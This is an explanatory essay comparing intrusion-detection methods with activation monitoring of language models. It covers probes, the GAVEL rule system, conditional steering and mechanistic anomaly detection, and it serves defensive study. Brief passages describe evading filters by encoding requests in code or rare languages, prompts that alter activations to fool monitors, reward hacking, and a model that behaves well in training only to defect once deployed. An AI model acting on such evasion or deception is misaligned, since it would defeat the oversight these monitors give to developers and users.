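# Signature rules and anomaly detection for monitoring the internals of language models

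## Two ways to detect intrusions, and what can be monitored inside a language model

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer or network for signs of attack and raises an alarm when it finds them. Security engineers have worked on such systems since about 1980, and most use one of two strategies. A signature rule describes something known to be bad and fires when it appears. An anomaly detector uses a model of normal behaviour and flags whatever lies far from it.

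Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now face the same choice. When they monitor the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, they can search for known signs of trouble or for anything unusual. Experience from intrusion detection could help them decide, if the two problems are similar enough.

### The two strategies

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper from 2000, gives definitions that still serve. Signature detection means deciding in advance which behaviour is undesirable and looking for predetermined signs of it. It catches known attacks quickly and cheaply, has trouble with attacks nobody has described yet, and needs constant updating. Anomaly detection means treating everything unusual for a particular user or machine as suspect and worth a look. It may catch new attacks,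 and also abuses of legitimate access that no policy spells out. On the other hand it tends to use more computing power, and an attacker can gradually teach the system that hostile activity is nothing special. (Some authors say "misuse detection" for the signature strategy. They mean the same thing.)

*Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (James P. Anderson Co., 1980) is the earliest work that Axelsson credits with the distinction. It was a consultancy report for a client whose computers already kept usage logs for accounting, and its premise was that these logs were enough to establish a normal range for each user. One target was the "masquerader", someone working under a stolen name and password. A masquerader has the legitimate user's permissions, so checking permissions doesn't reveal the intrusion. But the masquerader's activity adds to the real user's, and the extra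 use should show up in the logs. In 1987 Dorothy Denning turned the idea into a general model of an intrusion detection system, which many later systems drew on.

### One rule and one profile

Snort is a widely used network intrusion detection program. Its rule number 498, without the message text and some bookkeeping fields, looks like this:

```
alert tcp any any -> any any (flags:A+; content:"uid=0(root)"; sid:498;)
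```

Suricata's *Rules Format*, the manual page of a newer program with a very similar syntax, divides a rule into an action, a header and options. Here the action is "alert", and the header selects TCP traffic (TCP is the internet's main transport protocol) from any address and port to any other. The "flags" option restricts the match to packets that acknowledge earlier ones, and the "content" option gives the string to find.

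A UNIX machine prints the string when someone with full administrator ("root") rights runs the command "id". Intruders often run it to check whether a break-in has worked. Snort's *INDICATOR-COMPROMISE id check returned root* notes that administrators run it too, and that viewing a web page that documents the rule can set the rule off. Greg Herlein, a member of Snort's mailing list, got the alarm from an email exchange about the rule and considered disabling the rule for the mail port. Cardon (2001), in *Re: Test question*, suggested swapping the rule's source and destination instead, since the string matters more when it leaves the network than when it arrives. Herlein's alarm was a benign trigger, meaning that the rule matched exactly what it describes but the explanation was innocent.

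Real rules can be much more elaborate. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) lists the main techniques. A rule can require one string and forbid another, specify the distance between two strings, apply only to traffic from the server, use information stored from an earlier packet, or limit how often it fires. The engineer wants a rule narrow enough to fire only on a successful attack and broad enough to catch that attack's variants.

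The statistical profile in the 1980 report is about as simple. Take all of a user's past sessions that touched the same set of files, and compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of some measurement, say the length of the session. Report a new session of length $x$ if

$$\frac{|x-\mu|}{\sigma} > 2.58$$

If sessions average 40 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, any session shorter than about 14 minutes or longer than about 66 goes on the list. James P. Anderson Co. described this cutoff as the "five percent range", which looks like a mistake, because only about 1 percent of harmless sessions fall outside it if their lengths are normally distributed. The prototype reported a session if any of several measurements was out of range. With five independent measurements, nearly 5 percent of harmless sessions would go on the list.

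A second measure in the same report compared the hours at which a user logged on during two different days, by squaring the difference in logons for each of the 24 hours and adding up the squares. Five users scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41. A cutoff between 11 and 41 would report the two users with the most irregular logons. Either could be a masquerader or someone who works irregular hours, and the score does not distinguish between these. The report also notes that the test has nothing to detect for someone who logs on at all hours of every day.

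### Which strategy operators chose

Researchers had published a great deal on anomaly detection, but Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson found in 2010 that almost all intrusion detection systems in operation used signatures.

Today's evidence is less stark but supports the same conclusion. Teuwen and Zambon note that many security operations centres, the teams that receive and investigate an organisation's alarms, still rely heavily on signature systems. The data from the commercial centre they studied included about 290,000 rule revisions. People are also still writing rules. In November 2026, the forum of Emerging Threats, a large shared collection of rules, had threads on detecting a newly catalogued vulnerability nicknamed Java4Shell, as well as complaints about false positives from existing rules.

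Security teams now also use machine learning alongside rules. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 53 percent of respondents reported using it for threat detection, up from 51 percent a year earlier. Another question in the same survey put the use of AI and machine learning at 45 percent, so the figure depends on the wording. Only 16 percent rated AI-based tools extremely effective, and 13 percent rated them ineffective. In another SANS Institute survey, 67 percent named behaviour-based detection as the most effective method.

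Neither survey separates the two strategies, so these numbers do not measure adoption of anomaly detection and cannot update the 2010 finding with a percentage. Tools that use machine learning or monitor behaviour do not necessarily use anomaly detection. A classifier trained on labelled malware looks for known kinds of malware, and an alert that fires whenever a word processor opens a command shell is still a rule. Network monitoring probably still relies mainly on signatures, supplemented by learned components.

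### Tokens, layers, activations and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

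The vectors a language model computes between its input and its output are its activations. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each producing a vector of 8,192 numbers per token. That makes 655,360 numbers per token and over half a billion for a reply of a thousand tokens. An activation monitor reads some of these numbers while the model runs and raises alarms.

Nobody can make sense of such a list by looking at it. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that recognises one named property. To build a probe for threats, an engineer collects texts that contain threats and similar texts that don't, runs the model on all of them, and saves the activations $h$ at a chosen layer. A standard fitting procedure then finds a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

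$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for the threats and near 0 for the rest. When the model is in use, the monitor computes $p$ at each token and compares it with a threshold.

A probe is a signature method because someone has to name the property it detects and supply examples. Unlike a string match, it gives a degree rather than a yes or no. It learns whatever separates examples with the property from those without it, so a probe meant to detect threats may only detect angry vocabulary. GAVEL, a recent system, uses rules that combine several similar detectors. Mechanistic anomaly detection models normal activations instead, so it doesn't need labelled bad examples.

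Monitoring a model's activations may reveal things that the prompt and reply don't show. An attacker can get a request past a text filter by putting it into code or a rare language, but the model still has to process the request's meaning in order to comply, and some trace of that meaning should be in the activations. A model may also compute something that it never writes. For example, a false statement reads the same whether or not the model has represented the right answer internally. Probes also need little extra compute because they use activations the model computes anyway, while a second model reading the transcript has to process all of it again.

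A company that rents a model over the internet normally sees only text, so activation monitoring is mostly limited to those who run the model themselves. These arguments also don't prove that a probe will beat a good reader of the text. Whether it does depends on the task, and only experiments can settle it.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor watches 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful (the numbers are invented):

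| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful conversations that raise an alarm, 90 out of 100 or 90 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that do so, 999 out of 99,900 or 1 percent. The base rate is the share of all conversations that are harmful, here 0.1 percent. Alarm precision is the probability that an alarm marks a harmful conversation: 90 out of 1,089, about 8 percent. Axelsson calls this last quantity the Bayesian detection rate, because Bayes' theorem gives it from the other three:

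$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.001\times 0.9}{0.001\times 0.9 + 0.999\times 0.01} \approx 0.083$$

People often confuse the false alarm rate, which is 1 percent in this table, with the share of alarms that are false, which is 92 percent.

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful cases but also more harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. If two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends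 on neither the base rate nor the threshold, so a high AUROC alone doesn't show how many of a monitor's alarms would be real.

All these rates also depend on what counts as one event. Axelsson used blocks of ten log records and noted that a different unit might suit a different detector or attack. With language models, the unit could be a token, a message or a whole conversation. If errors were independent, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1 percent per token would raise an alarm in more than 99 percent of harmless 500-token conversations. Errors are not independent, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations, but a rate per token is still not comparable to a rate per conversation.

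### How far the comparison with computer security goes

Prompts and outputs are like network traffic because they pass between the system and the outside world, and anyone placed in between can read them. Activations are like system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. Both show what a system is doing while it runs. Security researchers have built detectors for system calls as well as network traffic. In a 1999 experiment that Axelsson reviews, Warrender and colleagues recorded the system calls of nine privileged UNIX programs, trained detectors on short sequences from some of the normal runs, and measured false alarms on the rest.

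Activations are only loosely comparable to system calls, because system calls come from a fixed list and have effects, while activations are continuous quantities that come before any effect. For an AI agent, a model that can run commands or send email, the closer counterpart of a system call is probably the command itself.

Where the recording happens matters in both fields. The hardest case for James P. Anderson Co. was the "clandestine user", who takes control of the machine and works below the level at which it writes its log. The software that runs a language model can copy the activations from outside the model, so a prompt cannot simply switch the recording off, but an attacker may still find prompts that change what the activations look like.

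Two differences affect almost everything that follows. The defender of a language model can rerun it at will. From a saved conversation, the same model will recompute the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. An engineer can delete one sentence from the prompt and see whether the alarm goes away, or try a new probe on last month's conversations. A network defender can replay captured packets through a new rule, but cannot ask the attacker to do it all again with one step changed. (Agents weaken this advantage, because the websites and tools they use may have changed by the time of the rerun.)

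The other difference favours the network defender, because network protocols have published specifications. The author of a rule for HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, can look up which field holds a page's address and what that field may contain. Activations have no such specification. Training produced them because they helped to predict text, much as the client's logs in 1980 were kept for the accountants. Nobody has documented what the 3,000th number at layer 40 represents, and it will represent something else in another model.

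This is a bigger problem for rules than for anomaly detectors, which can measure distance from normal without knowing what any single number means. It also weakens the precedent of 2010. Signatures were practical partly because HTTP is the same on every network, so thousands of networks could load a rule that one person had written. A probe's weights generally work only in the model that produced its training data. Rules over activations will be as widely reusable only if someone first develops a vocabulary that applies across models.

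## How a rule over activations works

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to build a vocabulary that applies across models. The idea comes from Snort and similar tools, whose users share the rules they write. The basic unit is the cognitive element, a named piece of model behaviour, such as making a threat, that is defined by a set of example texts. Anyone who runs a language model can record the activations these texts produce in it and train a detector on those recordings. The texts and rules can be reused across models, but each model needs its own detectors.

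The first version has 23 elements. Seven are directives to the user to buy, click, download, go somewhere, grant access, provide something or send something. Three are tasks: creating content, building trust and writing SQL database queries. Six are behaviors, such as threatening someone, posing as a human or agreeing with everything the user says. The other seven are topics, including taxation, payment tools and personal information. A token can have several elements or none.

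### From example texts to a detector

Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write about 300 short texts for each element, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for threats. They then instructed the monitored model to "think about" the named element while revising each text, and recorded the activations for every token of the revision. The detectors were less accurate when the researchers gave the model only the text or asked for a revision without naming the element.

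Naming the element presumably makes the model concentrate on it, but nobody tells the model to think about threats when it is in use. A detector could therefore learn traces of the instruction and fail on real conversations, so results on full dialogues matter more than accuracy on the example texts.

Each layer of a language model has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. GAVEL takes the attention outputs $a_t^{(\ell)}$ at token $t$ from a block of middle-to-late layers and places them end to end:

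$$r_t = \left[a_t^{(13)},\, a_t^{(14)},\, \dots,\, a_t^{(26)}\right]$$

Rozenfeld and colleagues ran most of their tests on Mistral-7B, a small open model. In that model, each of these 14 vectors has 4,096 numbers, so $r_t$ has 57,344. When they trained the detector on MLP activations instead, the average detection rate fell from 95.5 to 82.3 percent. More than half of the drop came from the racist content category, where the rate fell from 100 to 31 percent.

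The detector is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary of what came before. It has three layers of 256 units, takes in segments of five tokens, and outputs 23 probabilities. These don't have to add up to one, so a threat and taxation can both score high on the same token.

The training labels are cruder than that, because each recording counts as a positive example of the element it came from and as a negative example of the other 22. The threat quoted above demands money, yet in training it is a negative example of telling someone to send something. This shortcut lets people contribute texts for one element without labelling them for all the others. It seems to do limited damage, since in 54 percent of the malicious dialogues that GAVEL detected, some tokens had more than one active element.

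An engineer can write a new rule over existing elements without training anything. Adding a new element requires retraining the detector, but not the language model.

### From elements to a rule

Each element has a threshold, and the element counts as present when its probability exceeds it. The system keeps a presence vector $s_t$ with one entry per element:

$$s_t[c] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if element } c \text{ was present at any token in the window } W_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

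The window $W_t$ consists of the last $N$ tokens. In the experiments it usually covered the whole conversation, so an element that appeared once still counted as present until the end.

A rule is a Boolean formula over this vector, together with an action. The rule for phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information or clicking a malicious link) is

$$c_8 \wedge (c_2 \vee c_6 \vee c_{20})$$

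where $c_8$ is creating content, $c_2$ is telling the user to click or enter something, $c_6$ is telling the user to provide something, and $c_{20}$ is the topic of personal information. (Rozenfeld and colleagues also print a readable version of the rule, which has "grant" in place of "provide". That is a different element, $c_5$, and their table of predicates has $c_6$.)

Suppose a user asks for a text message that appears to come from a bank. As the model starts writing, $c_8$ switches on. When the model gets to "tap the link below", $c_2$ switches on too. This makes the formula true, so the rule fires before the model finishes the message. The system can then stop the model, substitute a prepared reply, or push the activations in another direction.

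The same rule has no element for deception, so read literally it also matches a newsletter that invites its readers to click a link. A CV would match too, because writing one means creating content that contains personal information. The rule would therefore trigger on benign text even if every detector were perfect, and the engineer would have to add an element or narrow an existing one to prevent this.

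A window over the whole conversation also ignores order and distance, so personal details in the second message and an unrelated blog post in the fifteenth together satisfy the formula. The syntax allows NOT, but none of the nine rules in the experiments uses it. A rule such as "medical advice AND NOT a warning" would fire on every answer that puts the warning last, because the rule is true until the warning appears.

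For operators who want a degree instead of a yes or no, GAVEL can score a rule that requires $k$ elements by the geometric mean of their probabilities:

$$S = \left(P(c_1)\,P(c_2)\cdots P(c_k)\right)^{1/k}$$

Two elements at 0.9 each give $S = 0.9$. One at 0.99 and one at 0.01 give about 0.1, although their ordinary average is 0.5. A missing element therefore keeps $S$ low, however strong the other one is. The operator can set a threshold on $S$.

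### How small errors add up over a conversation

Assume that each element misfires on 0.1 percent of segments, independently of the other elements and of the other segments. A conversation of 1,000 tokens has 200 five-token segments, so the probability that a given element appears falsely at least once is

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$$

For a false phishing alarm, $c_8$ has to misfire at some point and so does at least one of the other three:

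$$0.18 \times \left(1 - 0.82^3\right) \approx 0.18 \times 0.45 \approx 0.08$$

Elements that misfire once in a thousand segments therefore produce a rule that raises a false alarm in about one in twelve conversations where the model creates no content. If the model is writing an article, $c_8$ is correctly on, so a single misfire among the other three elements triggers the rule, and the false alarm rate rises to 45 percent.

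Independence is a simplifying assumption, and the real figure could be higher or lower. If one strange passage set off all four elements together, requiring all four would not reduce false alarms, and the rule would fire falsely in 18 percent of conversations. If each element's misfires instead came in runs of ten segments, each element would appear falsely in only about 2 percent of conversations.

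Shortening the window so that both parts must appear in the same segment would cut the false alarm rate from 8 percent to about 0.06 percent under the original assumptions. But the rule would then miss any scam that builds up over several messages, which is why Rozenfeld and colleagues used long dialogues.

The presence vector in effect takes the maximum of each element's probability over the window. Google DeepMind faced a similar choice with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with the alternatives. A plain average over a long prompt dilutes a short harmful passage among thousands of harmless tokens. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

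One replacement uses the highest-scoring token. Another averages the scores in every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. With equal weights, one token at 0.99 among nine at 0.05 gives an average of only 0.14. Kramár and colleagues found that a plain maximum was more accurate on long inputs than the older designs, although the arithmetic above implies that it should do badly there, because every extra token is another chance to misfire. Errors probably accumulate more slowly in practice than they would if they were independent, at least for that probe.

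### Results on nine kinds of misuse

To test GAVEL, Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write dialogues of 7 to 18 exchanges and GPT-5 check them. For each of nine kinds of misuse, they used 150 misuse dialogues, 50 of them to set the thresholds, and 500 harmless dialogues on closely related subjects. The harmless set for racism, for example, has questions about the culture and history of ethnic groups.

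The closest comparison is with a classifier that also uses attention outputs but has one label per kind of misuse instead of one per element. The table gives the rules and both systems' false alarm rates on the related harmless dialogues.

| Misuse | Rule | GAVEL | Per-category classifier |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Phishing | create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information) | 0% | 35% |
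| SQL injection | write SQL query AND incorrect SQL syntax | 0% | 3% |
| Delusion | conspiratorial AND (emotional OR posing as human OR sycophantic) | 0% | 7% |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 0% | 3% |
| Election content | create content AND electoral politics | 2% | 12% |
| Racism | create content AND ethnoracial identity AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 0% | 2% |
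| Tax authority scam | threaten AND taxation | 2% | 1% |
| Romance scam | emotional AND (any directive OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR posing as human) | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | personal information AND payment tools AND any directive | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the nine categories, GAVEL had a false alarm rate of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.07 and 0.97 for the classifier. Because the rates are rounded, a zero in the table means at most two false alarms in 500 dialogues. Under the independence assumption, the phishing rule could have so few false alarms only if each element misfired on no more than about one segment in 5,000.

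Phishing accounts for more than half of the classifier's false alarms. Without it, the classifier's average false alarm rate would be 3.5 percent. The classifier had a slightly higher AUROC than GAVEL on SQL injection, romance scams and e-commerce scams, so breaking behaviour into elements helped a lot in two or three categories and hardly at all elsewhere.

The comparison is also limited because the classifier trained on 9,000 malicious dialogues and no harmless ones. This was fair, since GAVEL's detector had no harmless examples either, but an engineer building an ordinary probe would include some. Those examples would need to resemble the harmful ones. Legilimens, another system in the test, trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless dialogues. It raised no false alarms on ordinary conversations but flagged 70 percent of the harmless dialogues closely related to harmful ones, presumably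 because its harmless training data looked nothing like them. The experiment supports using elements rather than broad labels when only harmful examples are available, but it doesn't show that GAVEL would beat a probe that also trained on closely related harmless dialogues.

The false alarm rates of zero are also not entirely stable. In the comparison of attention with MLP activations, the attention version of GAVEL had false alarm rates of 9 percent for racism and 14 percent for e-commerce. On one set of general-purpose chats, unrelated to any of the nine categories, the rate was also close to 9 percent.

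GAVEL's detector added 0.21 milliseconds per token to the 31.8 milliseconds Mistral-7B took without it, an increase of less than 1 percent, and needed about 150 megabytes of graphics memory. GPT-4, reading the text of the dialogues with the rule definitions in its prompt, detected about the same share of misuse (94 percent on average for both), but that means running a second and much larger model. For misuse that the user makes no effort to hide, monitoring activations therefore did not clearly detect more than having a capable model read the text, and the argument for it is mostly that it takes less computation.

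The same texts and rules also worked on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. For four categories, they also worked in Spanish and Mandarin. Detections were sometimes noisier on smaller models. These results are decent evidence for the shared vocabulary, though all four models are small.

### Exact logic over learned parts

A GAVEL rule's logic is as explicit as a Snort rule's, but every term in it is the output of a classifier that can be wrong. Snort can check exactly whether a network packet contains the string "uid=0(root)", so when its rule fired on an email about the rule, the only question was why the string was there. When a GAVEL rule fires, the same question arises, but the classifiers may also have detected something that isn't there.

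GAVEL shows which tokens set off which element, so an investigator can read the passage and judge whether it contains a threat. This settles many cases. It is less useful when the activations carry something that the text doesn't show, because the investigator then has nothing to check the alarm against. Catching such cases is one of the main reasons for monitoring activations.

An element's name can also differ from what its detector picks up. The election rule covers any content about electoral politics. GPT-4 flagged 30 percent of the harmless election dialogues when its prompt included the rule definitions, and none when it didn't. GAVEL, applying the same rule, flagged 1 percent. One explanation is that GPT-4 applied the rule literally, while GAVEL's detectors respond to something narrower than "creating content" and "electoral politics". If so, GAVEL's low rate depends on a mismatch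 between the rule's wording and what its detectors pick up, which someone who audits only the rule would not see.

Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that the rigidity of Boolean rules is a strength, even when the rules cover abstract concepts in a neural network. They say that where safety matters, people need an exact definition of a violation that others can inspect, and a classifier trained on a broad misuse category can't supply one. They also address the concern that nobody can write enough rules, saying that people can share them and software can draft them. They answer the objection that rules are subjective by saying that each organisation can choose and adapt its own. They don't propose GAVEL as a replacement for other safeguards.

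The reply is right about the logic of a rule. An organisation that wants to permit payment instructions but forbid them alongside threats can write exactly that rule and change it at any time. But the elements that rules combine are not exact. The element "conspiratorial", for example, matches any text whose activations in one model are similar enough to those of a few hundred texts written by GPT-4.1 to pass a threshold.

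Independent evidence supports keeping the rule outside the classifier. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), from Lexsi Labs, tests detectors that take a written rule and a scenario and classify whether the scenario breaks the rule. Its benchmark crosses two rules with two scenarios so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the right answer. All the fast detectors failed, including activation probes and dedicated guard models. Their outputs depended mainly on the scenario and little on the rule, and only step-by-step reasoning avoided this failure. In GAVEL, ordinary software evaluates the formula, so the rule is always applied, but its elements could still be responding to surface features of the scenario.

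A rule can also use probabilities instead of true-or-false conditions. *PL-Guard* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate how likely it is that each condition of a policy holds, then passes the estimates to ProbLog, a programming language for reasoning with uncertain facts. The conditions come from the text of prompts and replies, not from activations. On XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and safe ones that sound unsafe, it let through far fewer unsafe answers than a language model acting as judge, but refused more of the safe requests. Probabilities make this trade-off easier to see and adjust, but don't remove it.

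### Other building blocks for rules

The simplest alternative to GAVEL is a single probe for one kind of harm, with no composition. For example, Google's probes in Gemini monitor only for cyber misuse, and those in Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) monitor for reward hacking, where a model games the test it is being scored on. An earlier paper, *Activation Monitoring*, found that simple probes and text classifiers were about equally accurate and that their errors were uncorrelated.

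A single-purpose probe suits a harm serious enough to justify collecting thousands of examples, especially one that is hard to specify. It isn't obvious, for example, which combination of elements would distinguish cheating on a programming test from solving it. However, each new policy needs new data, and when the probe fires, it gives a score without an explanation.

Conditional activation steering, or CAST, comes closer to rules. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses two vectors to make a model refuse certain requests without refusing everything. Adding the behaviour vector to the activations makes the model refuse, and the condition vector determines when to add it.

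To find a condition vector for harmful requests, they ran 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones through the model, averaged the activations over each prompt, and took the direction along which the averages varied most. For a new prompt with activations $h$ and condition vector $c$, the software computes the similarity between $h$ and its projection onto $c$. Apart from a non-linear adjustment, this works out to

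$$\frac{|h\cdot c|}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

and the condition holds if the result is above a threshold $\theta$, or below it. A search over the training data picks the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison. For the model Hermes 2 Pro it settled on layer 7 and "below 0.048". Nobody would have guessed either number.

With this condition, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3 percent of harmful prompts instead of 19.3 percent, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0 to 2.4 percent. Lee and colleagues also combined conditions. With OR, a model can refuse both hate speech and legal questions. Reversing the comparison gives NOT, which lets a health assistant refuse everything that isn't about health, including kinds of request absent from the training data. This worked better when the permitted subject was very different from the rest.

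CAST did poorly in the GAVEL experiments, with an average AUROC of 0.68 and a false alarm rate of 60 percent. Rozenfeld and colleagues ran only its detection step, used long dialogues instead of single prompts, and always flagged scores above a threshold. On tax scams the AUROC was 0.08, which means CAST ranked nearly every pair of positive and negative examples in the wrong order. Reversing the comparison would raise that score to 0.92, and doing so in all three categories where CAST fell below chance would raise the average to about 0.82. This slightly overstates CAST's performance because it uses the test results to pick the direction, but CAST's own search is designed to make that choice. GAVEL would still be ahead. Its main addition to CAST is the AND, which lets a rule detect violations made up of elements that are harmless separately and appear at different points in a conversation.

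GAVEL and CAST both need example texts for every concept. An engineer could avoid that by building rules from parts the model already has. The obvious candidates are its neurons, the individual units inside the MLP, but for years most researchers considered them unusable. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that reacts to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The paper proposed using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and the hope is that each has a single meaning. Rozenfeld and colleagues decided against such features because sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and because nothing guarantees that the list will include a particular concept, such as posing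 as a human.

In October 2026 Cammarata, of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. He estimates that in the model Qwen3-32B roughly 90 percent of these units have one main job, about 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the share depends on how weak an activation one counts. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines. A monitoring rule that used this neuron to detect the Titanic would also fire on steam engines if its threshold were too low.

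*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), concludes that neurons can be described concisely and behave predictably. It also documents a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objects that the companion's figures on how few neurons matter at a time come from one model. Across 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A short list of neurons would then capture less of what a large model is doing, though it might still contain a good detector for one concept.

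Anthropic's evidence is more favourable to neurons, but it measures something different. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output instead of what activates it. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. The paper's own example shows why this isn't enough for a monitor. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the Gospel writer. Its output is clear, but a rule that used it to detect password cracking would also fire on text about the Gospel writer.

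*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons directly as detectors. Neurons chosen for what activates them and what they contribute generally recognised harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because the neurons need no labels, they could serve as a stopgap when someone first notices a new kind of misuse. Once there are a few hundred examples, a trained classifier is probably the better element to build a rule from.

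## How an anomaly detector over activations works

An anomaly detector needs a description of normal behavior. Security researchers had early success with a very simple description, the order in which a program makes its system calls.

### Normal sequences of system calls

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, took the idea from the immune system, which tells the body's own cells from foreign ones. They monitored programs that run with root rights, because those can do the most damage and have a limited range of behaviour. Suppose a normal run makes these calls:

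open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

(The call "mmap" maps a file into memory, and "getrlimit" looks up a limit on resources.) For each call, the software records which calls came one, two and three places later:

| Call | 1 place later | 2 places later | 3 places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
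| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

To check a new run, the software looks up every pair of nearby calls in this table. If the fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap", 4 of the run's 18 pairs are missing from the table, a mismatch rate of 22 percent. One altered call causes several mismatches because it belongs to several pairs.

For the mail program sendmail, Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 test messages that covered as many normal variations as they could think of. The messages produced 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 table entries, and almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls. They then attacked the program. With a window of six calls, the mismatch rate in successful attacks ranged from 0.3 to 4.2 percent. A harmless fault, in which two accounts kept forwarding the same mail to each other, scored 1.8 percent, well above the weakest attack, because the score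 measured only how unusual a run was.

Forrest and colleagues gave two conditions for the method to work. First, normal runs have to repeat the same short sequences of calls, which is likely because a program's code doesn't change and the calls are at fixed places in it. Second, an attack has to cause a short sequence that normal operation never produces. They expected the method to miss attacks that cause no new sequence, such as stealing a file in the moment before a program restricts access to it.

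Three years later, Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter's *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* compared four ways of modelling the same kind of data. The simplest stored every six-call sequence from normal runs and raised an alarm when enough of the latest 20 sequences were new. The most elaborate, a hidden Markov model, took about two months to train on the largest data set, while the others took a few hours. At suitable thresholds, the simplest method and the hidden Markov model each detected 96.9 percent of intrusions on average. A variant of the simplest method that also treated rare sequences as suspicious did worse than the rest.

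False alarm rates varied by orders of magnitude between programs, but much less between methods. Warrender and colleagues concluded that the choice of data to record mattered more than the method of analysis. Experiments on language models have since produced evidence on whether the same is true of activations.

UNIX has about 180 system calls, so software can list the normal combinations in a table. This doesn't work for activations, because they are continuous and two different prompts practically never produce the same vector. A detector for activations instead has to measure how far a new vector is from normal ones.

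### Unusual reasons instead of unusual inputs

Paul Christiano proposed a more ambitious goal in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post from November 2022. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model represents internally but doesn't report.)

His example is a diamond in a vault, with cameras pointed at it and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because it calculates internally that the diamond will stay where it is. If a thief is about to replace the diamond with a fake, the model may predict the same picture, so someone who reads only the prediction can't distinguish the two cases. But the internal calculations differ, and a detector that has a description of the normal one could flag the other,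 even if nobody had thought of fakes.

More formally, let $f(x)$ be a number that describes the model's output on input $x$, and let $D$ be a set of trusted examples. For a new input $x^*$, the deviation from the average is

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{D}[f]$$

The detector must determine how much of this deviation comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on $D$. If much of it comes from something else, the input is a mechanistic anomaly.

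An ordinary anomaly detector flags unusual inputs. Christiano's detector should flag any input that the model processes in a new way, even if the input looks ordinary, and should not flag an unusual input that the model processes in the usual way. He hopes this would catch a model that behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal, then stops once it is in use. The same parts of the model might be active during training and in use, but for different reasons.

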